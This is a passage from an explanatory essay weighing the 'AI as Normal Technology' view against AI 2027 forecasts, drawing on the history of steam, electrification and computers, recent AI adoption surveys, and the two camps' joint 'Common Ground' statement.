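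They chose electricity because they regard AI as a general-purpose technology, useful in many industries but only after each reorganises. Steam is another example. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whose work IMF (2025) summarises, found that steam raised British productivity only after 1830, and by less than historians had believed, partly because the industries that used it were at first a small part of the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that AI is a separate species, so they see no reason to look beyond ordinary technologies for past cases.

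Their critics attack that last step. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor infer continuity with past technologies from gradual effects, and then infer from that continuity that AI is normal. A technology unlike any other may still have gradual effects at first. Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow adoption in 2025, but one would also see slow adoption in the years before a takeoff.

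### What happened with the dynamo

The economic historian Paul David (1990) compared computers to electricity to explain why computers seemed to be doing so little for productivity. He wrote that an observer in 1900 might well have said that electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Productivity growth in Britain and the United States slowed between 1890 and 1913, although farsighted engineers could already describe how electricity would transform the factory.

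Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took roughly two more decades to reach half. Many owners had steam-powered plants that still worked, and it didn't pay to scrap them. Growing industries that were putting up new buildings anyway switched fastest.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the delay, but the causes David identified only partly apply to AI. A law firm can use a language model without waiting for its building to wear out, but it has to change who drafts, who checks and how it bills, which is more like rearranging a factory's machines. In an earlier and longer version of his paper, David (1989) warned that the analogy would have many limitations if taken very literally.

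Supporters of slow forecasts less often mention the productivity boom that followed electrification's slow start. In the 1920s, American manufacturing productivity grew about five percentage points a year faster than in the decade before, and David statistically attributed roughly half of that increase to the spread of electric motors. That contribution of about 2.5 points a year, though limited to one sector, is far larger than Acemoglu's 0.07%. Someone who reasons from electrification should expect a long wait and then a boom, so a small estimate for the first decade is weak evidence about the second.

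The analogy also doesn't give a date until one chooses which past technology to use and which year to count from. The table adds three historical delays to two possible starting points for AI: 2012, when deep learning began to win image-recognition contests, and 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| Technology | Start | Large effect | Delay | Same delay from 2012 | Same delay from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
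| Steam | 1769, Watt's patent | After 1830 | 61 years | 2073 | 2083 |
| Electricity | 1882, Edison's New York power station | About 1920 | 38 years | 2050 | 2060 |
| Computers | 1971, the microprocessor | About 1995 | 24 years | 2036 | 2046 |

The results run from 2036 to 2083. The delays get shorter down the table, so a forecaster could extend that pattern to expect an even shorter delay for AI. Three cases are too few to justify that expectation, but the prediction of a delay lasting decades is based on the same three cases.

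### How fast people are taking up AI

Adoption data should help to choose among these delays, but they depend heavily on what one counts. OpenAI reported 400 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2025 and 800 million that October. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they have recently used AI to produce goods or services. Under 4% said yes in autumn 2023, and over 9% did in summer 2025.

AI adoption doubled in about a year and a half on the Census measure. Electric motors' share of factory power doubled about every six years as it rose from 5% to 50%. The comparison makes AI adoption look relatively faster than it is, because a firm counts as a user however little it uses AI, while the figures for motors measure how much of the work they did.

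Narayanan's slides cite an August 2024 survey by Alexander Bick and colleagues, in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI but only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours involved it. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the low share as evidence of slow diffusion. But Acemoglu's inputs imply that AI will affect only 4.6% of the economy's tasks after ten years (19.9% × 23%), and the top of the survey's range was already about three quarters of that figure less than two years after ChatGPT came out. An hour in which somebody consults a chatbot isn't an automated hour. The survey still makes Acemoglu's 23% look low, although its range is too wide to show by how much.

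Newer business surveys show firms' spending on AI rising faster than the benefits. The newsletter Arpitrage, in *AI: A Normal Technology?*, describes a survey in which the share of finance firms investing in AI rose from 59% to 82% between 2025 and 2026. The firms believed their productivity had risen by more than the researchers could find in the firms' results. The researchers suspect that revenue lags, as it did with electricity. Arpitrage adds that the firms may be wrong about the benefit.

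The data fit neither forecast perfectly. People have started using AI much faster than the history of electricity would suggest, which is evidence against the longest predicted delays. But use has so far been slow to turn into measurable output, even in software, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about this step.

### A laboratory is its own first customer

Takeoff forecasters respond to this history by arguing that an AI company doesn't have to persuade a hospital or a regulator before it uses AI to write its own code. Its staff built the tools, know what they can do and can start using them before anyone else. If AI helps the company build better AI, it could become far more capable while other businesses are still deciding whether to buy an earlier version. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, researchers in AI 2027 develop superintelligence in relative isolation,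 whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to come from repeated exchanges between research and real-world use.

Anthropic's experience supports the first part of this answer, since its staff quickly adopted the company's coding agents. But its research sped up far less than its coding, much as releases on GitHub rose far less than commits. An AI company can avoid most of the delay from slow adoption, but its progress is still limited by the stages of research that AI speeds up less.

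In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the limits on powerful AI are mostly outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. To do a nurse's or a manager's job, an AI has to learn from experience in hospitals and offices, and their pace limits how fast it can learn. This argument doesn't depend on slow adoption within laboratories. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that AI research is nowhere near automating itself, that more fundamental problems remain than they had realised, and that the field may be unusually bad at finding new approaches.

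The argument about outside experience is strongest against an AI that can do every job. It is weaker against a superhuman AI researcher, because much of the experience that AI research requires comes from training runs and experiments inside the company. The researcher's successors might still need real-world experience, but it is unclear how much. One reader of the two sides' joint statement asked whether an AI would have to see 10,000 complicated travel bookings or whether ten would be enough. If AI research makes learning much more efficient, the need for outside experience will slow progress much less. Nobody has shown that it will, and existing models learned from far more text than any person reads.

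The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* goes further, disputing both that advanced AI would spread slowly outside the laboratory and that AI progress has strict speed limits. On adoption, both sides are predicting how customers would respond to a product that doesn't exist. Past technologies spread slowly partly because people had to reorganise work around them. A system that could do the reorganising itself would remove that cause of delay, but laws, contracts and equipment shortages would still slow adoption.

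### What the two sides agree on

In July 2025, several of the people involved spent two days at a workshop looking for a strong disagreement about the near future and didn't find one. They published the result in Asterisk that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen signed it for AI 2027, and Narayanan and Kapoor signed it for AI as Normal Technology. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, brought them together and wrote the first draft.

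Much of the statement depends on the term "strong AGI", which here means AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply.

| Subject | Shared view | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|
| AI before strong AGI | A normal technology that industries adopt gradually | The AI 2027 authors think this may stop being true somewhat earlier |
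| Existing tests of AI | AI could beat human experts on nearly all of them by 2027 or 2028 | Whether high scores show that AI can soon do the jobs |
| Simple errands, such as booking a flight on an ordinary website | AI may still be unreliable at the end of 2029 | The AI 2027 authors expect a fix, probably within ten years; Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer |
| Arrival of strong AGI | Probably not before 2029 | Medians of 2030 to 2035 for the AI 2027 authors; not soon for Narayanan and Kapoor |
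| Strong AGI within ten years | Would not be normal | How likely it is |

The first row is a larger concession by the AI 2027 team than it may seem. They accept that when AI automates one part of AI research, another part becomes the bottleneck, so research as a whole speeds up, but not dramatically. In return, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that strong AGI within a decade would mean their framework had failed.

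Some of the agreement is already out of date. By November 2026 Lifland and his co-authors gave roughly even odds to a similar milestone before 2028, so they can no longer be so confident that 2029 will look much like today. In the statement, both sides also agree on policy. They want AI companies to be open about their safety measures, and they think a secret, rapid rise in capability would be dangerous.

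Several forecasts that people treat as conflicting are compatible, because some are about capability and others about economic effect. Acemoglu predicts productivity statistics, and Narayanan and Kapoor's "decades" refers to changes in the economy and society. Forecasts of an automated coder or a superhuman AI researcher are about what a system can do. A company could have an automated coder in 2029 and Acemoglu could still be right about the decade to 2034, if other firms were slow to use it and research produced no other economic gains in the meantime.

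Someone who forecasts AI technology well may still forecast its effects on society badly. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote an essay predicting what AI would be like by 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology eerily accurate, but say he conceded to one of them that his predictions about its effects on society had mostly got the direction wrong.

Sorting the claims this way leaves two disagreements. The first, about capability, is whether automating AI research would lead to superintelligence or stall for lack of outside experience. The second, about economic effect, is whether firms would take decades to adopt a superintelligent system, as they did with electric motors, and it matters only if such a system exists. Current adoption data have little bearing on the first disagreement. Evidence that AI had begun to improve itself would bear on it, and Narayanan and Kapoor say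 they would then consider their whole thesis more likely to be wrong.
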